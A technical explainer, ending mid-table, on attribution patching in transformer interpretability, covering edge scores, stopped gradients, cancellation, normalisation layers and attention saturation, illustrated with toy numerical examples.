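In the toy model, the gradient is 0.5 at $r_1$ and 1 at $r_2$. Subtracting the second from the first gives the gradient at layer 2's read, −0.5. Isolating the gradient for a single head, or for its query input alone, requires a separate copy of that input. Kramár and colleagues get the same result by taking the gradient at the query, key or value and carrying it back through the weights and normalisation that produced that vector, without adding gradients from the rest of the stream.

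One backward pass is enough for all the edges, because each $\delta w_i$ depends only on the sender and each $g_j$ only on the receiver. However, the number of dot products grows with the square of the number of components. In Pythia 2.8B, the dot products already require more compute than the vectors do, even when each MLP layer counts as a single component.

EAP also fails completely when the metric is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a popular measure of how far the patched model's output distribution is from the original one. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so it is at a minimum on the unpatched run and its gradient there is zero. Every edge then scores 0, however large its exact effect. Attribution scores at any other interface have the same problem. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* avoids it by using task-specific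 metrics.

### Choosing an effect by stopping gradients

Software for computing gradients can treat a value as a constant in the backward pass while still using it in the forward pass. Stopping the gradient at a component's write removes all routes through that component from the score. For the embedding in the toy model, the possible stops give four different results:

| Gradient stopped at | Embedding's score | Routes that remain |
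|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | All four |
| Layer 1's write | 0.5 | Direct; through layer 2 |
| Layer 2's write | 3 | Direct; through layer 1 |
| Both writes | 1 | Direct |

Each row estimates the effect of patching the embedding while holding the writes listed in that row at their base values. Putting the stop on the state $r_1$, instead of on layer 1's write, would also cut the direct route and leave a score of 0.

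Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use stopped gradients to trace direct effects inside a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divide each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, which they call *subcomponents*. A subcomponent reads its input along one direction and writes along another, and its activation $a$ is the dot product of the input with the reading direction. The ordinary derivative of one subcomponent's activation with respect to an earlier one includes indirect routes through the subcomponents in between. They calculate the direct effect of a source $c'$ on a target $c$ as follows:

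1. Run the model on a prompt and record every subcomponent's activation.
2. Start the backward pass at the target's activation, $a_c$.
3. Stop the gradient at every subcomponent other than the source, so that none of the others can relay the source's influence.
4. Multiply the remaining derivative by the source's activation, and by a weight $g_{c'}$ that is 0 when the model can do without the source on this prompt.

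$$\mathrm{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'}$$

The star marks the stopped gradients. This score ends at the target, whereas an EAP score includes everything that happens after the receiver. It also uses the source's full activation rather than a difference between two runs, which implicitly compares the source with itself set to zero.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The largest positive attribution to "her" comes from a subcomponent of layer 3's attention output matrix, and removing that subcomponent changes the top prediction to "his". Tracing the attributions backwards leads to a value subcomponent at "princess", and from there to layer 0 subcomponents, one of which is active on female names, among other things. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that these attributions are local measures. Stopping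 gradients determines which routes are included, but the estimate along each remaining route is still linear and can fail where, for example, an attention softmax is saturated.

### Direct logit attribution

Computing a write's direct effect on the output doesn't require a backward pass, because the logits are a linear function of the writes, apart from the final normalisation. In *direct logit attribution*, the dot product $w_i\cdot d$ measures how strongly write $i$ pushes towards one answer token over another, where $d$ is the unembedding vector of the first token minus that of the second. Applying this to the change in a write between two runs gives the score of that write's edge to the output, again ignoring normalisation.

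The measure takes little compute, but it misses every component that affects the output only through other components. Kramár and colleagues point out that a write before the final token position has no direct effect. In the name task, the heads that detect the repeated name at the second subject would therefore score zero, although the model needs them.

In their letter-counting experiment, Li and colleagues use this measure to shortlist the top 192 of Pythia-410M's 384 heads. They then patch these heads one at a time to cut the list to 48, and use those to build the sets they test jointly. The ranking can be quite rough, because it only has to place an important head in the upper half.

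They judge a set by two tests. For *removal*, they zero the selected writes and measure how much of the effect of the letter counts disappears. For *recovery*, they replace the writes with averages from prompts with the opposite counts and measure how closely the output moves to match, with a penalty for overshooting. Random sets of the same size from the same layers removed 2% to 7% of the effect, against at least 66% for the chosen sets. When they instead chose the same number of heads by ranking each head's exact patch, the sum of the two scores was lower in all four arrangements, by up to 0.17 out of a maximum of 2. That loss comes from judging heads one at a time, not from linear approximation, because the rankings used real interventions.

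Li and colleagues also prove that if the sum of the direct pushes differs from the real change in the output by at most $\varepsilon$, the error as a fraction of the total effect $\Delta$ is at most $\varepsilon/|\Delta|$. The counts shifted the logit difference by 0.24 when all the Bs came first and by 3.18 when the order was random, so the same absolute error could be about 13 times as large a fraction of the total effect in the first arrangement.

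### Effects that cancel

Suppose a write has a direct effect of +2 and an indirect effect of −1.9, because a later layer undoes most of it. The true total is 0.1, and small errors in the gradient estimate of the indirect part have large consequences:

| Error in the indirect effect | Estimated indirect effect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.9 | 0.1 |
| 5% too strong | −1.995 | 0.005 |
| 10% too strong | −2.09 | −0.09 |
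| 10% too weak | −1.71 | 0.29 |

A 5% error in the indirect effect can shrink the score to a twentieth of its true value, and a 10% error can reverse its sign. The relative error grows 19-fold in the total because the indirect effect has a magnitude of 1.9 and the total only 0.1. Exact patching avoids this problem because it measures the total in one step.

Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation causes real misses by dividing the direct effect by the total effect for neurons in Pythia-12B, on a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country. This ratio would be 20 in the example above, and its median was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The three most serious misses that their remedy corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit the cancellation explanation well, but the third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect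 routes.

The remedy, *GradDrop*, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers. Each time, it stops the gradient at one layer's contribution to the residual stream, at all token positions. If $\hat\Delta_\ell$ is the score with layer $\ell$ stopped, the combined score on one prompt pair is

$$\hat c_{\mathrm{GD}} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |\hat\Delta_\ell|.$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because stopping the component's own layer always gives 0.

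If the write from the example is in layer 5 of a 24-layer model and the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the plain score is 0.005. If a single later layer does all the compensating, stopping that layer gives 2, stopping the write's own layer gives 0, and stopping any of the other 22 gives 0.005. The combined score is $(2 + 22\times 0.005)/23 \approx 0.092$, about 18 times the plain one. The combined score would be the same if the 19 later layers shared the compensation equally, provided they acted in parallel.

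The combined score averages the absolute values of $L$ different effects, each with one layer frozen, so it estimates neither the total effect nor the direct effect. Even with a perfect gradient, it would be $(2 + 22\times 0.1)/23 \approx 0.18$ in this example, nearly twice the true total. This does little harm in a method meant to choose components for exact patching, but the score shouldn't be read as an effect size.

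GradDrop adds $L$ backward passes, or $(L+1)/2$ if the software reuses intermediate results. If each backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, a 24-layer model needs the equivalent of 48 extra forward passes, or 25 with reuse, on top of about four for plain attribution patching. GradDrop also helps less when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for single pairs but not for larger sets. They also leave it out of their edge method, where it would multiply the compute needed for the dot products and where opposing routes already appear as separate edges.

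### Backup heads

When effects cancel, the exact total is correct and the estimate is wrong. A different problem arises when backup heads, like those in GPT-2 small's name task, compensate for the main head after a researcher patches it. The exact total can then be small for a head that normally contributes most to the output.

A small model with two heads shows what happens to each measure. The main head writes $p$, which is 1 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run. The backup head writes $\max(0,\ 0.8-p)$, which is 0 on the clean run and 0.8 on the corrupted run. The metric is the sum of the two outputs.

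| Direction | Direct effect of the main head | Exact total effect | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising ($p$ from 1 to 0) | −1 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Denoising ($p$ from 0 to 1) | +1 | +0.2 | 0 |

In the noising direction, the backup head is off and its slope is zero, so it contributes nothing to the gradient, and the attribution score is five times the exact effect. In the denoising direction, the backup head is already active on the base run. Its slope of −1 cancels the main head's slope of +1, so the attribution score is zero even though the exact effect is not.

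Exact patching shows whether the model's answer depends on the main head. Here it mostly doesn't, since removing the head lowers the metric by only 0.2. To find out how much the head contributes while the model is intact, a researcher needs the direct effect, which requires holding the backup head at its base value. Path patching does this with a real intervention, and a stopped gradient does it approximately. The ordinary noising score also equals the direct effect in this example, but only because the backup head doesn't respond to small changes on the clean run. If it responded slightly, the score would move towards the total effect.

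Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that such compensation could hide components from their method, because they judge it against the exact total effect. They expect GradDrop to help somewhat, since one of its terms removes the compensating layer's response. In the small model, GradDrop helps in the denoising direction, where stopping the gradient through the backup head's layer restores a score of 1, but not in the noising direction, where there is no gradient to stop.

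### Circuits built from edges and from nodes

Edge scores are more detailed than scores for whole writes, but more detail is useful only if it leads to better circuits. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB* (2025), provides a common test. A method proposes circuits of several sizes, and the benchmark measures each circuit's *faithfulness* $f$, which is 1 when the circuit behaves like the full model on the task. With $\mathcal{C}_k$ as the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the model's edges, two measures summarise the curve:

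$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)|\,dk.$$

Higher values of the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and lower values of the circuit–model distance (CMD) are better. In practice the benchmark measures $f$ at a few sizes and approximates the integrals with a sum.

The two measures disagree when a circuit outperforms the model. If $f$ is 1.5 at half the sizes and 1 at the rest, CPR is 1.25, which is better than the 1 for a perfect match, while CMD is 0.25, which is worse than the 0 for a perfect match. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, suggests CPR for finding the parts that make a model perform well and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including parts that work against the answer. However, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware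 Backpropagation* (2025) notes that a method that correctly identifies strong negative components will include them early, which lowers $f$ and worsens CMD.

To compare circuits built from nodes (whole components) with circuits built from edges, the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. The first toy model has six edges. A circuit that keeps the embedding and layer 1 as nodes uses five of them. It leaves out layer 2's negative write, so the metric rises by 3 instead of 1.5. An edge circuit gets the same result with three edges: embedding to layer 1, embedding to output, and layer 1 to output. The node circuit's other two edges lead into layer 2, which is not in the circuit.

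Every node circuit is also an edge circuit of the same size under this rule, so the best edge circuit is at least as good as the best node circuit, though a search may not find it. In the toy model, the two edges with the highest absolute scores are the one from layer 1 to the output and the one from layer 2 to the output, but a circuit of only those two does nothing because no edge carries the input to either layer. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a related difficulty, in which the effect of intervening on one pathway can depend on another that enters the same component. EAP scores each edge with the others at their base values, so its ranking doesn't account for either kind of dependence.

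The evaluation can also hide the difference between edges and nodes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that most studies test a circuit by preserving all outgoing connections of its components, even when the method selected only some of them. This can make the circuit look better than it is. In the toy model, preserving only the edges from the embedding to layer 1 and from layer 1 to the output raises the metric by 2, while preserving every outgoing connection of the embedding and layer 1 raises it by 3.

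Better scores seem to produce better circuits, though not always. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared circuits built with EAP, with EAP-IG (a version that averages gradients over several points) and with exact patching scores. EAP-IG circuits were more faithful than EAP circuits on many tasks, but circuits built from exact scores were sometimes more faithful than either. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports that its own method achieves results comparable to EAP and EAP-IG on the benchmark's two measures, across three tasks and four model families.

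In later results on the benchmark, the ranking of two methods depended on the measure. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared JuntaLearner with MAttr on 12 combinations of model and task, using circuits made of attention heads, MLPs and the input embedding. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. But when $1-\mathrm{CMD}$ was summed over the 12 combinations, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of a possible 12 and MAttr scored 1.0.

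Overshooting can also mean that a circuit omits computation the model uses. For the "princess" prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that on their own gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's 0.586. They then used an optimiser to search for the most damaging way to switch the omitted subcomponents back on, fully or partly, and the probability fell below 0.0005. With a circuit of 150 subcomponents selected to withstand this test, the probability was 0.443.

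## How normalisation layers change the scores

The toy models so far had no normalisation, and direct logit attribution does not account for it. In GPT-2, every gradient that reaches the stream has passed through at least one normalisation step. The derivative of this step can be worked out by hand, and it explains part of the gap that Nanda found between scores for writes and scores for states. Below, *norm* means the whole step and *divisor* the number it divides by.

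### The derivative of the norm

Call LayerNorm's learned scale $\gamma$ and its shift $\beta$. RMSNorm, which Gemma models use, doesn't subtract the mean, and divides by the root mean square instead of the standard deviation. In both cases, let $r$ be the vector just before the division, with $d$ coordinates and length $|r|$. The division gives

$$n(r) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{r}{|r|}.$$

The result has length $\sqrt d$ whatever the length of $r$. Nanda compares the operation to projecting a point in the plane onto a circle.

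Now add a small vector $v$ to $r$. Write $\hat r = r/|r|$ for the direction of the stream. To first order the length grows by $\hat r\cdot v$, and the quotient rule gives

$$n(r+v) - n(r) \approx \frac{\sqrt d}{|r|}\,\big(v - (\hat r\cdot v)\,\hat r\big).$$

The bracket is $v$ without its component along $r$, so the norm removes the part of a small change that points along the current stream vector. It rescales the rest by a factor that shrinks as that vector gets longer. In the circle picture, moving a point straight outwards doesn't change its projection onto the circle.

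Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, derives the full Jacobian of LayerNorm, which is the matrix of all its partial derivatives:

$$J_{\mathrm{N}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\gamma)\left(I - \frac{\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top}{d} - \frac{\hat x\hat x^\top}{d}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the divisor, $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones and $\hat x = r/\sigma$. The second term in the bracket removes any change that adds the same amount to every coordinate, and the third removes the component along the stream. Real code adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so a fraction $\epsilon/\sigma^2$ of that component survives, which is negligible unless $r$ is tiny.

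The shift $\beta$ doesn't appear in the Jacobian. In GPT-2 small, Nanda finds that it raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", a third of the typical logit difference. Both runs contain the same shift, so it cancels out of both exact effects and attribution scores.

### Small relative to the stream

Doubling both $r$ and $v$ leaves $n(r+v)$ unchanged. The norm therefore responds only to the size of a change relative to the stream, and a linear estimate is accurate only if that ratio is small. Suppose a component adds a vector at right angles to the stream, in exactly the direction that the metric reads. The estimate ignores the growth in the stream's length, so it is too high:

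| Length of the change, as a multiple of the stream's | Exact effect | Score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0995 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.707 | 1 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.949 | 3 | 216% |

Nanda expects most small patches to be safe. Much of the stream has nothing to do with the task, and unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually almost at right angles. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so the normalisation removes very little of a small patch.

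This argument fails for a write that makes up much of the stream, because such a write is related to the stream. If a write has half the stream's length and is at right angles to everything else in it, its cosine with the stream is 0.5. Removing the write then causes a large change, part of which is along the stream. This is most likely for early writes, because they join a stream that contains little else.

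Nanda uses relative size to explain why the first MLP in GPT-2 small scored badly. His second possible reason is that this MLP seems to act as an extension of the token embedding, and with only about 50,000 possible tokens, there may be nothing meaningful on the straight line between two embeddings. Both explanations predict a poor match for this component, so the result doesn't show which is right.

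### Three replacements before the final norm

Replacing a whole state is the largest change possible at one position. A two-dimensional example shows what the norm does to the score, even when nothing else separates the state from the output. Let the metric be

$$M = u\cdot\frac{r}{|r|}, \qquad u = (-1, 1),$$

and let the base state be $r = (1,0)$, where $M=-1$. The gradient is $u$ without its component along $r$, divided by $|r|$, which is $(0,1)$. If we instead hold the divisor at its base value of 1, the gradient is all of $u$.

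| Source state | Exact effect | Plain score | Score with the norm held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,1)$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $(0,3)$ | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| $(2,0)$ | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the first row, the state rotates 90 degrees and keeps its length. The plain score includes the gain in the second coordinate but misses the loss in the first, because the first coordinate lies along the base state. The second source state points in the same direction as the first but is three times as long. The real norm removes the extra length, while both estimates include it. In the last row, only the length changes, so the metric doesn't change. The plain score is correctly zero, but holding the norm constant gives a nonzero score.

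With $\theta$ as the angle between the two states, and subscripts for the base and source runs, the general formulas for this metric are

$$\text{exact} = M_s - M_b,$$

$$\text{plain} = \frac{|r_s|}{|r_b|}\,(M_s - M_b\cos\theta), \qquad \text{constant norm} = \frac{|r_s|}{|r_b|}\,M_s - M_b.$$

Holding the norm constant gives the exact answer when the two states have equal length. Otherwise, it can be less accurate than the plain gradient, as in two of the three rows.

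Nanda expected state scores near the last layer to be almost perfect, since little remains after that point except a linear map to the logits. They weren't, and he blames LayerNorm. The formulas limit how much of the error the final norm can explain. In the name task, the metric runs from $-x$ to $x$. If the two final states have equal length, the plain score recovers a fraction $(1+\cos\theta)/2$ of the exact effect, which is half at 90°, three quarters at 60° and 93% at 30°. A large error at the final state therefore requires the two runs' states to point in very different directions or have very different lengths. Researchers can check both using the activations already recorded in the two forward passes.

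### Moving the interface past the norm

The gradient can instead be taken with respect to the normalised vector $r/|r|$, which has base value $(1,0)$ and source values $(0,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The metric is linear in this vector, with gradient $u$, so the scores are 2, 2 and 0, all exact. This requires no extra computation because the forward passes have already done the division.

Measuring after the final norm instead of before it also doesn't change the causal question. Only the output step uses the last state at the answer position, and that state alone determines the output of the step's norm. The two interfaces are therefore equivalent, and the choice between them can change only the error of the gradient estimate.

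An earlier state has many readers, and each one normalises a different vector. For example, the MLP in layer 5 normalises the state between that layer's attention and MLP. The attention layer in layer 6 normalises that state plus the MLP's write, and later layers normalise longer sums. Replacing the output of the MLP's norm changes only what the MLP receives, so it is a patch of the MLP's read. The score is more accurate than one taken just before that norm on the same read, but it is no longer a score for the state. No single normalised vector could stand in for the state, because each later reader's vector includes writes that the model has not yet computed at that point.

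For a write at the answer position, a researcher can also compute the exact direct effect on the output by adding the change in the write to the final base state, normalising the result and multiplying by the reading direction. This takes one vector operation per write and no further run of the model, and it removes the approximation that direct logit attribution makes by ignoring the norm. Measuring the write's indirect effects still requires a gradient or an exact patch.

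### Treating the norm as a constant

Many methods hold the divisor constant in the backward pass. Nanda suggests stopping its gradient or, in his TransformerLens library, overwriting the divisor with its cached value so that no gradient flows through it.

The rule is convenient for path attribution. With the divisor $\sigma_j$ fixed, and leaving out the learned scale and shift, what a component receives is a weighted sum of the earlier writes:

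$$\frac{1}{\sigma_j}\sum_{i<j} w_i,$$

where each $w_i$ has had its mean subtracted if the model uses LayerNorm. Each write then makes a separate contribution to the read. With the real norm, changing one write changes the divisor for all the others, so the effect of an edge depends on every other edge into the same reader.

Freezing the norm removes the routes that pass through the divisor. The score then estimates the effect of a different experiment, in which the researcher replaces the vector but keeps the divisor from the base run. The values 2, 4 and −1 in the example are the exact effects in that experiment. They are errors only if we want the effect of ordinary activation patching, which lets the model recompute the divisor. Freezing is a modelling choice, and calling it a correction hides that it changes which effect the score estimates.

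*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) adopts the rule for a different reason. Its method, relevance patching, keeps the form of the attribution score but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, a technique for dividing a network's output among its internal activations. An activation's relevance is its value times its coefficient. The technique is designed to make the relevances in each layer add up to the same total, a property called conservation.

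The true gradient through a normalisation layer breaks conservation because it is orthogonal to the layer's input, which makes their dot product zero. In the example, the base state $(1,0)$ times the gradient $(0,1)$ gives a total relevance of 0, although the metric is −1. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call this "relevance collapse". Holding the divisor constant gives a coefficient of $(-1,1)$ and a total of −1, as conservation requires.

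But conservation doesn't guarantee agreement with activation patching. Conservation applies to the coefficient times the base activation, while RelP multiplies the coefficient by the difference between two runs. For the second source state in the example, RelP gives 4 instead of 2, even though relevance on the base run is perfectly conserved. The prompts that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use for the name task differ only in which name goes where, which probably keeps the two runs' states at similar lengths and so suits the rule. RelP also holds attention weights and parts of the activation functions constant, so its closer match to exact patching on states and MLP outputs isn't evidence for the norm rule alone.

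*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* presents Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a method that freezes the norm in the backward pass, adjusts the gradient of the attention softmax, and normalises gradients. The researchers removed these changes one at a time and found that each had contributed to the method's performance, but they leave the theory of why each one helps to future work. Their main test measures the faithfulness of the circuits that GIM finds, and a rule can improve the selection of components without bringing any individual component's score closer to that component's exact effect.

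Freezing the norm gives misleading scores when a component affects the metric by changing the divisor. Suppose the metric is the second coordinate of the normalised state, so that $u=(0,1)$. The base state is $(4,3)$, to which one component contributed $(4,0)$. Its length is 5, so the metric is $3/5 = 0.6$. If the component writes zero in the source run, patching in that value changes the state to $(0,3)$, which has length 3, and the metric rises to 1.

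| Patch | Exact effect | Plain score | Score with the norm held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove $(4,0)$ from $(4,3)$ | 0.4 | 0.384 | 0 |
| Add $(4,0)$ to $(0,3)$ | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The component never writes in the direction that the metric measures. It lowers the metric by lengthening the stream, which makes normalisation scale down everything else in it. The frozen score misses this effect whichever run is used as the base. The plain score detects it only when the component is active on the base run. Otherwise, a small step in the component's direction is at right angles to the stream and doesn't change its length to first order.

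Nanda considers the frozen rule principled if a model doesn't use LayerNorm to compute anything, and "pretty broken" if it does. He leaves open which is the case, and doubts that attribution patching is the right tool to find out. For most small writes the choice matters little. With a single final norm, the frozen score minus the plain one is

$$M_b\,\frac{\hat r\cdot\delta}{|r_b|}.$$

The gap is 0.4% of the metric's base value when the change is a tenth as long as the residual stream and has a cosine of 0.04 with it. For a state, the gap can be as large as the effect.

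### Where the model puts its norms

The analysis so far assumes a norm before each sublayer, as in GPT-2. Other designs put it elsewhere, which changes what the stream contains and which tensor counts as a write. Let $F$ be an attention or MLP sublayer with Jacobian $J_F$, and let $\mathrm N_{\text{out}}$ be a second norm with Jacobian $J_{\text{out}}$.

| Position of the norm | New state | Jacobian of the new state |
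|---|---|---|
| Before the sublayer | $r + F(\mathrm N(r))$ | $I + J_F J_{\mathrm N}$ |
| After the addition | $\mathrm N(r + F(r))$ | $J_{\mathrm N}(I + J_F)$ |
| Before the sublayer and on its output | $r + \mathrm N_{\text{out}}(F(\mathrm N(r)))$ | $I + J_{\text{out}} J_F J_{\mathrm N}$ |

When the norm comes before the sublayer, the identity matrix $I$ represents the route that stays in the stream and skips this layer's norm. Emadi warns that the identity term doesn't guarantee that the gradient stays large, since other terms can cancel it. For example, if layers alternately add and subtract half of the stream, the gradient shrinks by a quarter every two layers.

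When the norm comes after the addition, every route passes through it. The stream is no longer a plain sum of writes, because each norm rescales everything written before it. The rules that add edge scores into write and state scores must therefore include these scale factors. "The state after this layer" also becomes ambiguous, since it could mean the vector before or after the norm. A write's gradient equals the gradient at the vector before the norm.

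An advantage of this design for state scores is that a researcher can move a state patch past the norm at any layer without changing what the score measures, because only the norm uses the vector that enters it. In GPT-2, this is possible only at the final norm.

Emadi also trained a few models of each design, each with 774 million parameters. In two of the three runs with the norm after the addition, the weight gradients in the first 34 layers were at most $7\times10^{-6}$, compared with 0.04 in the last layer. Those two runs had stopped improving early in training, so they are poor evidence about attribution in models that train successfully.

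In the third design, two vectors could be called "the write": the sublayer's raw output and the rescaled vector that the second norm produces from it. The model adds only the rescaled vector to the stream, and that vector is the write under the definition used here. The exact effect of patching is the same for either vector as a whole, so the choice between them changes only the error of the gradient estimate. The three-case example applies again, with the raw output in place of the state. If the raw output changes from $(1,0)$ to $(0,3)$ and everything after the norm is linear, the estimate is 3 at the raw output and 2, the correct value, at the write.

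Single attention heads are harder to score because their outputs are added together before the second norm and so share a divisor. Suppose one head contributes $(3,0)$ and another $(0,4)$. The sum has length 5, so the layer writes $(0.6, 0.8)$, leaving out constant factors. If a patch sets the second head to zero, the layer writes $(1,0)$. The first head's contribution grows from 0.6 to 1, although its output hasn't changed. In such a model, a head has no write of its own, and its score depends on how the researcher treats the divisor. The head scores still add up to the layer's score at the raw output, but that score generally differs from the layer's score at the write.

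### Four interfaces in one Gemma model

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) works mainly with Gemma3-27B, which applies norms to its sublayers' outputs. The researchers add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. To improve detection, they train a vector that they add to the output of the MLP's last weight matrix, before the norm rescales it. To switch individual learned features on or off, they add a vector after the norm, just before the MLP output is added to the residual stream, so the norm doesn't rescale the vector.

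One appendix plots gradient attribution by token and layer at four interfaces: the residual stream, the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the average over attention heads. The gradients come from the loss on a fixed target answer, across 400 concepts and 19,200 trials. The MLP and attention outputs are the vectors after the output norms, but only the captions specify this.

The paper's one conclusion from all four plots is that several tokens at the boundaries between speakers' turns, such as "user" and "model", have strong attribution in the middle-to-late layers. The paper doesn't compare the interfaces with one another, so it doesn't measure how much the choice of interface matters in this model.

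Some of the differences would follow from the architecture alone. Another appendix in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* defines gradient attribution as the derivative alone, not multiplied by a difference between two runs. If the plots used that definition, the plot for normalised MLP outputs would be identical to a plot for the state at the end of each layer, because the model adds the normalised MLP output into that state with derivative one. Any contrast between those two plots would have to come from whatever multiplies the gradient. The plot for heads needs more caution, because its gradients pass back through the output norm and averaging over heads can cancel scores of opposite sign.

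## Attention outputs, values, scores and patterns

An attention head can affect the model's output through which tokens it takes information from, what information it takes from them, or both. An attribution score for the head's output doesn't separate these effects. Separating them requires patching the quantities inside the head.

### From query to head output

In symbols, a head with query $q$ at one position, and keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$ at the tokens $j$ up to that point, computes

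$$s_j = \frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(s), \qquad z = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j,$$

where $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a key. The $s_j$ are the attention scores and the $\alpha_j$ are the attention weights, which add up to 1. The weights at one position form a row of the head's *pattern*, the table of weights for every pair of positions.

| Interface | What a patch changes | What its effect measures |
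|---|---|---|
| Query at one position | That position's row of weights | Where this position looks |
| Key at one token | How strongly each later position attends to the token | Whether later positions look at this token |
| Attention score or weight for one pair | One link | Whether the strength of this link matters |
| Value at one token | What later positions receive from the token, with the pattern unchanged | What the head moves |
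| Head output at one position | The whole weighted sum | Both together |

A head can receive information through one of these inputs and affect later heads through another. In Nanda's edge scores for the name task, heads that detect the repeated name strongly affect head 6 of layer 8 through its values. That head then affects the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output, which changes which name they attend to.

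The prompt pair determines which of these effects can show up. If the query is the same in both runs, patching it does nothing, even if the head couldn't work without it. Kramár and colleagues score head outputs as well as queries, keys and values partly for this reason. Nanda also notes that a name-copying head needs a match between its query, which carries the repeated name, and the keys, which carry the names in the sentence. Patching only the query works when both prompts have the same names in the same places, because a query from a sentence about other people would have no matching key.

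The effects of separate patches also needn't add up to the effect of patching the head output. Writing $\delta$ for the source value minus the base value,

$$\delta z = \sum_j \delta\alpha_j\, v_j + \sum_j \alpha_j\,\delta v_j + \sum_j \delta\alpha_j\,\delta v_j.$$

Suppose a token's attention weight rises from 0.01 to 0.99 and its value from 1 to 2, while the only other token has value 0. Patching the weights raises the head's output by 0.98, and patching the value raises it by 0.01. Patching the output itself raises it by 1.97. The remaining 0.98 arises only when the weights and the value change together.

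The output matrix maps $z$ linearly to the head's contribution to the residual stream, so the exact effect and its gradient estimate are both the same whether we patch $z$ or that contribution.

### A worked example of saturation

Now suppose the values stay fixed at 1 and 0, and the metric is the head's output. The weight on the first token is 0.01 in the base run and 0.99 in the source run, so the exact effect of patching the row is 0.98.

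With two tokens, the weight on the first depends only on the gap between the two attention scores:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}, \qquad s_1 - s_2 = \log\frac{\alpha_1}{1-\alpha_1}.$$

The gap rises from −4.595 to 4.595, a change of 9.19. The slope of the weight with respect to the gap is $\alpha_1(1-\alpha_1)$, which is 0.0099 in the base run. The estimate at the attention scores is therefore $0.0099\times 9.19 \approx 0.09$, less than a tenth of the exact effect.

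At the weights, the gradient is $(1,0)$ and the change is $(0.98,-0.98)$. Their dot product, 0.98, is exactly the change in the output because the output is linear in the weights.

The row of attention scores determines the row of weights and affects the metric only through it, so the two rows are equivalent interfaces. The gap between 0.09 and 0.98 is therefore entirely estimation error.

The size and direction of the error depend on where the weight starts and ends:

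| Weight on the first token | Exact effect | Estimate at the attention scores | Estimate at the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 to 0.01 | −0.98 | −0.09 | −0.98 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 to 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.15 | 0.49 |

Nanda expected roughly this pattern. He says the linear estimate should work when, for example, a weight moves from 0.3 to 0.7, but warns about weights that start near 0 or 1. If a weight saturates only after the patch, as in the last row, the estimate is too high. This does less harm when the scores are used as a filter.

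With more tokens, let $g_j$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to weight $\alpha_j$. The derivative with respect to an attention score is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k \alpha_k g_k\Big).$$

The factor $\alpha_j$ makes this tiny for any token that the head currently ignores, however useful its value would be. For a token with nearly all the weight, the bracket is tiny instead. *Echo* (2026) derives the corresponding result for the query. With the matrices $K$ and $V$ holding the keys and values as rows, the Jacobian of the head output is

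$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,V^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(\alpha)-\alpha\alpha^\top\big)K.$$

The middle factor goes to zero as attention concentrates on one token, whatever the keys and values are. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses the same softmax derivative to trace attributions back to queries and keys, so it also passes little attribution through a saturated head.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimates that a patch must raise an attention score by about $\log(1/\alpha)$ before a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large. For example, raising the score by 4.6 brings a weight of 0.01 to about one half.

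### One weight or a whole row

The equivalence holds only if the researcher replaces the whole row. Let the two values be 3 and 2, so that they still differ by 1, and compare patching the row with patching each weight alone:

| Patch | Weights afterwards | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 and 0.99 | 2.01 | |
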